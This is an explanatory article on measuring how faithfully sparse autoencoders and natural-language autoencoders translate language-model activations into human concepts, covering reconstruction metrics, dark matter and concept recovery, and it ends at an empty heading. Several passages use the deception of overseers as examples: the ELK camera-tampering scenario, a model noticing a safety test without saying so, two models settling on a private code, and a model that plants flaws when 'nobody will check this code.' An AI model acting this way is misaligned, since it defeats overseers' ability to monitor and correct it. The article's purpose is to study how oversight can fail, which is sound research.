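# Measuring the cost of translating a model's concepts into human concepts

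## What is being translated, and what would its cost be measured in?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in human terms, what happens inside a neural network. Much of it concerns language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and rewrites that list layer by layer until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. People who want to oversee a model by looking inside it have to translate its activations into concepts they already have. The translation loses some content, and what remains can take many words to express. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure that cost.

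The thing to be translated is a model's activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled decimals. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a translation method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example. Claude completes a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude has produced a word of the second line, the activation already seems to represent the rhyme. An overseer who wants to know the rhyme at that point has only the decimals to read.

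### Why neurons seldom match concepts

In many layers of a language model, each position in an activation is the output of one neuron. These neurons seldom stand for a single concept, so we usually can't translate an activation by looking up what each position means. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

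The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions (positions in the list) by giving each concept a direction, meaning its own pattern across many positions. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, so when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference causes few problems when concepts are sparse (each is rarely active), because two overlapping concepts then rarely occur together.

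*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a network represents two concepts with a single number. The network adds 1 when the first concept is present and subtracts 1 when the second is. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each concept independently appears on 5% of inputs, this happens on 0.25% of them, and the rule captures about 95% of the variation in each concept. The best linear rule (multiply the number by something, add a constant) captures 50%, however rare the concepts are. How much of an activation can be interpreted therefore depends partly on the method used to read it.

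Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Two concepts can have directions at right angles to each other but diagonal to the axes of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts without the concepts interfering. Bricken and colleagues give another case, which comes from the training objective. In their example, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts that context's token correctly and has a one-in-three guess for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model has a one-in-two guess in every context, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers loss, so it favours the mixed neuron.

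### Dictionaries of features

If concepts are directions, the job is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of them from many activations. Each entry is a feature: one learned direction, meant to stand for one concept. The SAE rebuilds an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The encoder half computes the strengths. For each feature it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ and sets any negative result to zero. The decoder half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training penalizes the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, and it also penalizes the strengths themselves, which drives most of them to zero. In the dictionary that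 Bricken and colleagues examine most closely, 4,096 features stand in for 512 neurons. One of those features responds to Arabic script, which no single neuron in the model picks out.

Papers in this field often use "feature" both for what the network represents and for the SAE's estimate of it, though the two may differ.

Features also come without names. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the usual remedy, which is to have another language model write a label, such as "legal clauses", based on the texts that activate the feature most. Translation by SAE therefore takes two steps, from numbers to features and from features to words, and either step can introduce errors.

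For the line break in the couplet, an SAE might return four active features labeled "text ending in 'it'" (strength 5), "rhyming verse" (3), "carrots" (2) and "rabbits" (1). These labels and strengths are invented, but the method produces short lists like this one.

### A sender, a message and a reader

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats translation as communication. A sender wants to convey an activation to a receiver, within some tolerance for error. The sender transmits a short list of the active features and their strengths, and the receiver uses a decoder to rebuild an approximate activation. The message can also be in English. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into English, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation.

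The friend in this story is a piece of software. A human overseer has no use for a rebuilt list of decimals and wants to know what the model will do. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the feature strengths as the explanation, but acknowledge that, strictly, someone must still interpret the features to get a statement in words.

Three quantities could serve as the cost. The first is lost fidelity, the gap between the original and what the receiver rebuilds. Researchers measure it on the activation itself (explained variance) or by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts text (loss recovered). The second is the length of the message in bits, called its description length. The third is the number of mistakes a reader makes when using the explanation to predict what the model will do. The reader's accuracy on that test is usually called simulatability.

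Fidelity and length should be measured together. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's actual behaviour from it. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. They then divide the explanation's length into a part that depends only on the model and a part that depends on the distance between the model's components and the reader's concepts. The second part differs between a specialist and a newcomer, so it has no single value.

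The dictionary raises the same difficulty. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the decoder as part of what the sender transmits, though its share per activation approaches zero as the number of messages grows. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that both sides already have it and leave it out of the count. This difference matters little between two machines, but a person has to learn what the entries mean before understanding the first message, and neither convention measures that effort realistically. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that interpretability methods have focused on faithfulness to the model and could benefit from considering the human reader and the act of communicating.

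### The cost is a curve

A longer message can reduce loss, so the cost of a translation depends on how much error is acceptable, much as the space needed to store a photograph depends on how much blur is acceptable. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory makes this precise. For each tolerated amount of error (the distortion), it gives the smallest number of bits needed (the rate).

Suppose the four invented features from the couplet have directions at right angles, so that leaving one out adds the square of its strength to the error. Suppose too that naming a feature and giving its strength takes 20 bits. The sender does best to start with the strongest.

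| Features sent | Bits | Squared error left | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 39 | 100% |
| "text ending in 'it'" | 20 | 14 | 36% |
| + "rhyming verse" | 40 | 5 | 13% |
| + "carrots" | 60 | 1 | 3% |
| + "rabbits" | 80 | 0 | 0% |

Every row gives a legitimate cost. To compare two dictionaries fairly, one has to fix the error and compare lengths, or fix the length and compare errors. Even then, one dictionary may do better for short messages and worse for long ones. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum faithfulness and looking for the simplest explanation that meets it. This picks one point on the curve, but someone still has to choose the minimum.

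In the "carrots" row, a sixty-bit message leaves only 3% of the error but omits the rabbit, the one item that would tell a reader how the poem ends. Squared error measures how much of the activation a feature accounts for, which may have little to do with how much the feature matters to an overseer.

Mencattini and colleagues point out that the curve also doesn't show whether a feature mixes several concepts. Suppose "text ending in 'it'" and "rhyming verse" always occurred together, at the same relative strengths. A dictionary could then merge them into one feature and send both in 20 bits with an error of 5, while the purer dictionary still has an error of 14 at 20 bits. The merged dictionary is better by rate and distortion but harder to read, because its first entry no longer stands for one concept. Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring purer features can never improve the best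 achievable curve and often makes it worse. They therefore treat the mixing of concepts as a third axis beside rate and distortion. Measuring it directly requires knowing the true concepts, which researchers know in toy models but generally not in real ones.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

An overseer here means anyone who must decide whether to trust or correct a model, such as a developer, an auditor or a regulator. Overseers need to understand the model well enough to do three tasks.

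An overseer has to predict behaviour on untried inputs, so an explanation that only summarises the cases it came from is not enough. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the activation contains some information about the feature. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour. The sixth, and most demanding, is that the explanation predicts what happens in altered situations it was not fitted to. In the couplet, that would mean predicting how the second line changes if someone removes "rabbits" from the activation.

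An overseer also has to find what a model represents but leaves out of its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond and chooses its actions by predicting what a security camera will show. Some sequences of actions tamper with the camera so that it still shows a safe diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some form have computed that the camera was tampered with, but the predicted video doesn't show the tampering. Anthropic's account of NLAs gives a more immediate example, in which a model may represent that it is undergoing a safety test without writing this in its output.

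The remaining task is to distinguish a true account of the model from a plausible false one. Christiano and colleagues imagine training a reporter, an added component that answers questions about what the system has computed, on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answers. That training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the people made no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly and get identical scores. Their answers differ only when tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is a translation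 problem. Language models make this task harder because they write so well. Feldhus and Kopf note that the explanations they generate are more plausible than those of other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful. A fluent but false claim in an explanation is called a confabulation.

### How a good score can miss all of this

Fidelity measures test whether a decoder can rebuild the activation, not whether a human overseer can understand the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the reconstruction objective forces the English to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In principle, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could converge on a private code in which a sentence about the weather stands for "rabbit". The overseer would then learn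 nothing, and the score alone would not reveal the problem because it would be perfect. To guard against this, the training procedure starts both models from ordinary summaries of text and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting.

Length is an incomplete measure for a different reason. SAEs are designed to give short descriptions of activations, whereas *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues for short descriptions of the computation, the steps that turn inputs into outputs. A message that lists "rabbits" as active doesn't specify what the later layers do with it, and prediction on new inputs depends on that. *Explanation for Whom?* objects more broadly that properties such as faithfulness and sparsity describe how an explanation relates to a model but reveal little about whether it answers the user's question.

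Averaging the reader's errors over ordinary inputs can hide a rare but serious failure, even though these errors look like a safer measure because prediction is itself one of the three tasks. In the idealized setting of Mencattini and colleagues, each active concept adds a direction of length 1 at right angles to the rest, and omitting a concept raises the average error by that concept's frequency. Suppose 20 concepts are active on average, and one further concept, "nobody will check this code", is active on one input in a thousand. When it is active, the model plants a flaw. A dictionary that lacks only this concept has an average error of 0.001, compared with about 20 for an empty message, and its messages are if anything slightly shorter. A reader who believes that the model always writes sound code predicts it correctly 999 times in 1,000.

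The reader fails every task even though the fidelity lost and the reader's errors are both close to zero and the messages are at most as long as they would be with a complete dictionary. This happens because the few wrong predictions fall on the inputs that matter. The dictionary has no entry for the concept behind them, so the reader can't find it by reading more carefully, and the false account agrees with nearly everything the reader has seen. A tester could give rare inputs more weight in the score, but would first have to suspect which ones to include.

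## How much of a model survives reconstruction from dictionary features?

To see what an SAE loses, one can compare an activation $x$ with the version $\hat{x}$ that the SAE rebuilds from its features, and square the distance between them. The raw number means little, because activations are far larger in some models than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial rival that ignores the input and always returns the average activation $\bar{x}$:

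$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. Many papers report the fraction itself, called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Both measures depend only on squared distance. If the SAE's squared error averages 2 and the rival's averages 20, the FVU is 0.1 and the explained variance is 0.9.

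L0 counts how many features the reconstruction needs:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of features with } f_i > 0]$$

An L0 of 64 means that 64 features are active per token on average, and a barely active feature counts as much as a strong one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set this number directly in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI. Their "TopK" SAE keeps the $k$ most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. They also describe how a dictionary could score perfectly on both explained variance and L0 without finding any structure. An infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate entry for every possible activation and rebuild each one exactly from a single feature, so explained variance and L0 would both be 1.

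### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A small squared error can hide an important omission, as with the missing rabbit in the couplet. To measure the damage to the model's predictions, researchers run it on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and let the later layers continue from there. They then compute the model's loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token, and a loss of 3 corresponds to 5%.

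Loss recovered puts the damage on a scale. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the common form of it:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces every number in the activation with 0. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse.

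If a model's loss is 2 when intact, 3 with the SAE in place and 13 with the activations zeroed, the SAE recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%. Despite this high score, the typical probability of the right token has dropped from 14% to 5%. A separate, much smaller model with a loss of 3 would also score 91% if it replaced the whole network.

The score is high because the baseline is very poor. Most of these SAEs rebuild the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, so zeroing it erases everything the earlier layers computed. The model's loss of 13 is then worse than the loss from spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, which is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A milder baseline is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many tokens. One could also use its average for the particular token. With invented losses for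 these two baselines, the same SAE scores as follows.

| What replaces the activation in the baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 13 | 10/11 = 91% |
| The average activation | 6 | 3/4 = 75% |
| The average activation for that token | 4 | 1/2 = 50% |

The choice of baseline doesn't change how SAEs at the same layer of the same model rank, but it makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.956 and 0.970 for SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model. To convert those scores back into losses and judge the damage, a reader also needs the intact loss and the baseline loss.

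Loss also depends only on the probability given to the token that came next in the text. Suppose the intact model gives 50% to "rabbit", 40% to "habit" and 10% to "cabinet", and using the SAE swaps the last two probabilities. If the next word is "rabbit", the loss is unchanged and the SAE recovers 100%, even though the model would now write "cabinet" instead of "habit" 30% of the time. Many papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities across all tokens. Here it is 0.3 × ln 4, about 0.42, whereas identical predictions would give 0. KL divergence is more useful to an overseer who wants to know what a model might do as well as what it usually does.

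### Converting lost accuracy into lost training

Gao and colleagues argue for a different scale: the amount of training compute an intact model would need to reach the same loss as the large model with the SAE inserted. One can read this amount off a scaling law, which is a fitted curve relating a language model's loss to the compute used to train it.

As an invented example, let the loss be $1 + C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is training compute as a share of what the full model used. The full model ($C = 1$) then has a loss of 2. A loss of 3 requires $C^{-0.1} = 2$, so $C = 2^{-10}$. On this curve, the SAE that recovered 91% of the loss leaves a model that predicts as well as one trained with about 0.1% of the compute. The result depends heavily on the curve, and with an exponent of 0.15 it would be about 1%.

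The curve also shows why the raw increase in loss can mislead when models differ in strength. Raising the loss from 2 to 2.5 is equivalent to cutting training compute 58-fold, while raising it from 4 to 4.5 is equivalent to a cut of less than fivefold. Reducing the loss by a given amount takes far more training when the loss is already low, because the easier improvements have already been made.

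Gao and colleagues applied the conversion to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, using an SAE with 16 million features. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered with the zero baseline. Both numbers can be right. If zeroing raises the loss by 11, as in the example above, the missing 1.8% is an added loss of 0.2, which on the invented curve is equivalent to a sixfold cut in compute.

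That figure is two years old and concerns a model several generations behind. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) repeated it as its example of how much SAEs degrade a model's performance, and no newer compute-equivalent figure seems to have replaced it. This is probably because the conversion is expensive, as it requires a family of smaller models trained in the same way as the large one.

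Pythia is such a family, and results from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, allow a rough estimate. They measured the loss of nine models on Wikipedia text, with and without an SAE. Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 without the SAE and 3.205 with it. Pythia-1.4B, a fifth of the size, has a loss of 3.190 without an SAE, so it predicts slightly better than the larger model does with one. Pythia's developers trained all sizes on the same amount of text, which makes training compute roughly proportional to size. Pythia-6.9B with its SAE therefore performs like a model trained with a little under 20% of its compute. These SAEs are small, with 16,384 features for the 6.9B model, and a larger dictionary would probably do better. The estimate is still roughly similar to OpenAI's.

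Much of a language model's accuracy comes from common, easy predictions that even a badly damaged model can make, so a compute-equivalent of 10% doesn't mean that the SAE found 10% of the model's concepts. GPT-4 with an SAE may also fail on different inputs than a smaller GPT-4 would. All these figures come from inserting one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, and their errors can accumulate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that methods based on activations are not yet fully satisfactory in how faithfully they capture the model's mechanisms, and gives this as one reason to take apart the parameters instead.

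### Do SAE errors hurt more than random ones?

Two errors of equal size can affect a model's output very differently, because later layers respond strongly to some directions in an activation and hardly at all to others. According to Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors change the output more than random errors of the same size. For each activation in GPT-2 small, Gurnee substituted either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction shifted the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. It also increased the loss two to four times as much.

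Gurnee called the errors pathological and ruled out two simple causes. One was shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to return activations that are too short. The other was that errors on neighbouring tokens add up, but the gap remained when Gurnee changed only one token. The gap also varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points, and many others were far worse. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. If SAEs make systematic errors in places that matter, reducing the squared error further might not make them more faithful.

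Later work traced most of the effect to the comparison with random directions. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and a random direction mostly points where activations seldom go. A model may well tolerate such noise better than any realistic change. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, tried a more natural disturbance, pushing activations towards other real activations. Lee (2024) explains that computing this direction involved subtracting the original activation, so the push also removed part of it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a baseline that doesn't use the original activation. Compared with this baseline, the KL divergence from SAE errors is no longer pathologically high. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its results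 on directions.

SAE errors in GPT-2 thus seem to do about as much harm as other errors that resemble the activations' natural variation, which suggests that the SAE isn't selectively dropping what the model needs most. This finding doesn't change how much loss the SAE adds. It also means that explained variance is a loose guide to damage, since at a score of 0.9, the missing tenth can do more or less harm depending on its direction.

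### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild its dark matter. Some of it is there because the dictionary is too small, but Gao and colleagues found that a larger dictionary only helps up to a point. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes their result as

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

where $L$ is the share of variance left unexplained, $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, $B(k)$, is a floor that no number of features removes. With the values that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, a dictionary of 16 million features with 128 active leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained, and 18% would remain with an infinite dictionary. They suspected that activations contain something other than sparse features, with pure noise as the extreme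 case.

Engels and colleagues studied the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, using SAEs that other groups had released for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. On about 247,000 activations, they tested how well a linear formula could predict the SAE's error from the original activation. Depending on the SAE, the formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and for 15% to 72% of the error vector itself. An SAE might have been expected to capture an error that is a simple linear function of its input, so there seem to be whole groups of directions that SAEs mostly fail to learn. Larger SAEs also struggled on the same tokens as smaller ones.

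The formula splits dark matter into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

for a dictionary of $W$ features. This gives 31% at 16,000 features and 22% at a million. The nonlinear part stayed near 12% throughout. If the trend continues, an unlimited dictionary would leave about 19% of the variance unexplained, of which 12 points would be nonlinear.

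Several tests suggest that the nonlinear part isn't just a set of features the SAE has yet to learn. If it were a sum of nearly perpendicular features, a linear formula should predict its size from the activation, but such a formula predicts the size of the nonlinear part much less well than that of the linear part. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are modest, and I put more weight on the first test.

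An overseer also can't dismiss the nonlinear part of the error as noise. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to how much of the error they had restored. The model therefore uses the nonlinear part, even though nobody has a dictionary that captures it.

Attempts to shrink the nonlinear part of the error have had little success. A slower and more careful method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Outputs of SAEs at neighbouring components of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on clinical text alone. Their error was smaller than that of general-purpose SAEs for the same model, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. Specialisation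 seems to help SAEs learn the features that remain in the linear part of the error, but not to reduce the nonlinear part.

The cause of the floor is still unknown. *The Geometric Wall* links how SAE error scales at each layer to the curved shapes (manifolds) that activations form. A dictionary builds activations from straight directions, so it needs more and more features to follow a curve closely. But Shi and colleagues point out that needing more features for a finer fit doesn't by itself imply an error that never goes away. They also reject inferring the floor from superposition, because the known limits on separating overlapping features apply to linear readouts, while an SAE's encoder is nonlinear. And they warn that papers use "dark matter" for quantities that aren't interchangeable, such as the unexplained share of an activation and the share of a traced computation that passes through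 error terms.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Delisle and Tan documented a further weakness of explained variance in November 2026. A few tokens, often including the first in a text, produce enormous values in a few dimensions of the activation. These massive activations can be almost independent of the text's content. They make later layers attend to those tokens, and the model relies on them. But because variance depends on squared distance, they also outweigh the rest of the activation in the measure.

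Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in activations lies along the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. The share was 93.1% at the middle layer of Pythia-160M and 69.3% at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. A reconstruction that got this one direction right and guessed the average for everything else would have an explained variance of about 0.93 and 0.69, respectively.

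The arithmetic is simple, because errors along the dominant direction and errors at right angles to it add up. If $w$ is the share of variance along that direction,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is about equal to the error outside that direction multiplied by $1-w$. The SAE on Pythia-160M misses 14.9% of the variance outside the dominant direction, but that variance is only 6.9% of the whole, so the reported FVU is 0.149 × 0.069, or about 1%. The table gives results for five of the models, all with SAEs that keep 64 features active.

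| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Explained variance | Explained variance outside that direction | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Explained variance is most misleading for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside one direction. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest explained variance in the table but also the smallest added loss.

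The dominant direction also distorts comparisons between layers. In Pythia-1.4B it holds 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer. Two SAEs that each capture this direction almost fully and miss 20% of the remaining variance would explain about 99% of the total variance at layer 12 and 82% at the last layer.

The size of the distortion depends on what researchers do to the activations before they compute the score. For example, not all of them centre the data by subtracting the average activation. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 9 half the time and 11 the other half, and a useless SAE always returns 10. Its squared error and the variance around the average are both 1, so the explained variance is 0, as it should be. Someone who skips the centring divides the error by the mean squared activation, which is the average of 81 and 121, or 101,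 and reports an explained variance of 99%.

Centring isn't enough to deal with massive activations, because they occur on only some tokens and so count as variation around the average. Delisle and Tan centred their data and still got the figures above. Gao and colleagues centre differently, subtracting from each activation the mean of its own numbers, and then scale it to length 1 so that no token can outweigh the rest. For the same OpenAI dictionary on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations and 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. Some groups drop the extreme tokens instead. With Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs released for Qwen models, removing about 0.8% of the activations reduced the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Leaving out only the first token works for Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant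 share falls from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stays at 99.7%.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back unchanged to the reconstruction, so that the SAE no longer uses features to represent it. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cuts the added loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065, probably because an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurs. In the other eight models the added loss falls by 0.6% to 11%. Across all nine models, between 11% and 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction remains unexplained.

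## Does good reconstruction show that the right concepts were found?

Leaving out one rare concept, such as "nobody will check this code" in the earlier example, hardly raises a dictionary's average error. A dictionary can even lack many rare concepts and still score near the maximum. Suppose a model has 400 common concepts, each active on 5% of tokens, and every active concept again adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. A concept active on a share $p$ of tokens contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, so the common concepts contribute 400 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 19. Another concept that is equally strong when active, but active on only one token in 10,000, contributes about 0.0001. A dictionary that leaves out only this concept still has an explained variance of 0.999995.

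A thousand such concepts together contribute 0.1. A dictionary that lacks these 1,000 of the model's 1,400 concepts still scores about 0.995. If the model processes a billion tokens a day, each missing concept is active 100,000 times a day. Learning them would barely reduce the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimize.

### A test with known concepts

Nobody has a list of a real model's concepts, so researchers who want to count the concepts an SAE misses build artificial activations from concepts they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as concepts, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. The most common concepts appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. They then trained four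 kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size (3,200) and L0 (20).

The four SAE variants differ mainly in how they choose active features. TopK keeps the same number of features for every activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, so some activations get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and switches the feature off when its strength is below that threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, which tends to put general concepts in the first dictionary entries.

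All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common. The other three could explain as much variance partly because the most common 9% of concepts account for almost 60% of all activity.

Rarity isn't the whole explanation, though. When Korznikov and colleagues made every concept equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, at an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. A concept counted as found if a dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves training less room to settle on another way of rebuilding the data.

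The TopK result gives some support to SAEs, because it shows that training on activations alone can find the true concepts. The artificial data is also open to question. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a concept and its nearest neighbour there averages about 0.15, which they estimate is the crowding that a billion concepts would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The figure is about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so Korznikov and colleagues set their SAEs an unusually crowded problem. But their concepts occur independently of each other, while those in SynthSAEBench are correlated and form hierarchies ("dog" can be active only when "animal" is), which makes them harder to separate.

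No SAE recovered everything on SynthSAEBench either. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true concepts best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before picking the next, rebuilt activations well by exploiting overlaps between concepts, without learning the concepts. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran four SAEs on the same data at an L0 of 20, the SAEs ranked in the same order on explained variance and recovery, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. Matryoshka beat BatchTopK on recovery in the SynthSAEBench paper but not in theirs, so recovery must depend a good deal on training settings. Explained variance sometimes tracks recovery, but researchers can't tell when it does without knowing the true concepts.

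Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Its concepts are linear directions by construction, which is the case SAEs were designed for, so an SAE that fails the test is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing would be weaker evidence that it will work on one, since real activations may not have that structure.

### When a wrong dictionary scores better

A dictionary of wrong concepts can even reconstruct activations better than a dictionary of the right ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) made artificial activations from 50 perpendicular concepts, of which 11 were active on average, and compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5. One contained exactly the true concepts and had a squared error of 4.88. The other was trained in the ordinary way, and its entries mixed several concepts, but its squared error was only 2.73.

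When only five features can be used at a time, the correct dictionary has to leave out most of what is active. A mixed entry includes part of whatever usually occurs with its main concept, like the merged entry in the couplet example. It can also subtract part of a concept that usually doesn't occur with the main one. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" feature might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter". In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, so the mixing doesn't come from a failure to find it.

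An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but in the 50-concept test it left many entries correct, while an L0 that was too low damaged all of them. This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to fix L0 and prefer the SAE with the smaller error. A method that always found the true concepts would lose this comparison at any L0 below the true one.

The right L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the dictionary. An entry that stands for one concept should be almost perpendicular to most activations, because most activations don't contain that concept, while a mixed entry overlaps with many. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the point where these overlaps stop falling. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B that point is around 200, and features also identify known concepts best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.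 The method is only a rough guide, and the best L0 may differ between features. At an L0 of 750, some entries seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. A list of 50 active features is easier for an overseer to read than a list of 200, but each feature on it is more likely to be a blend of concepts.

### Dictionaries with random parts

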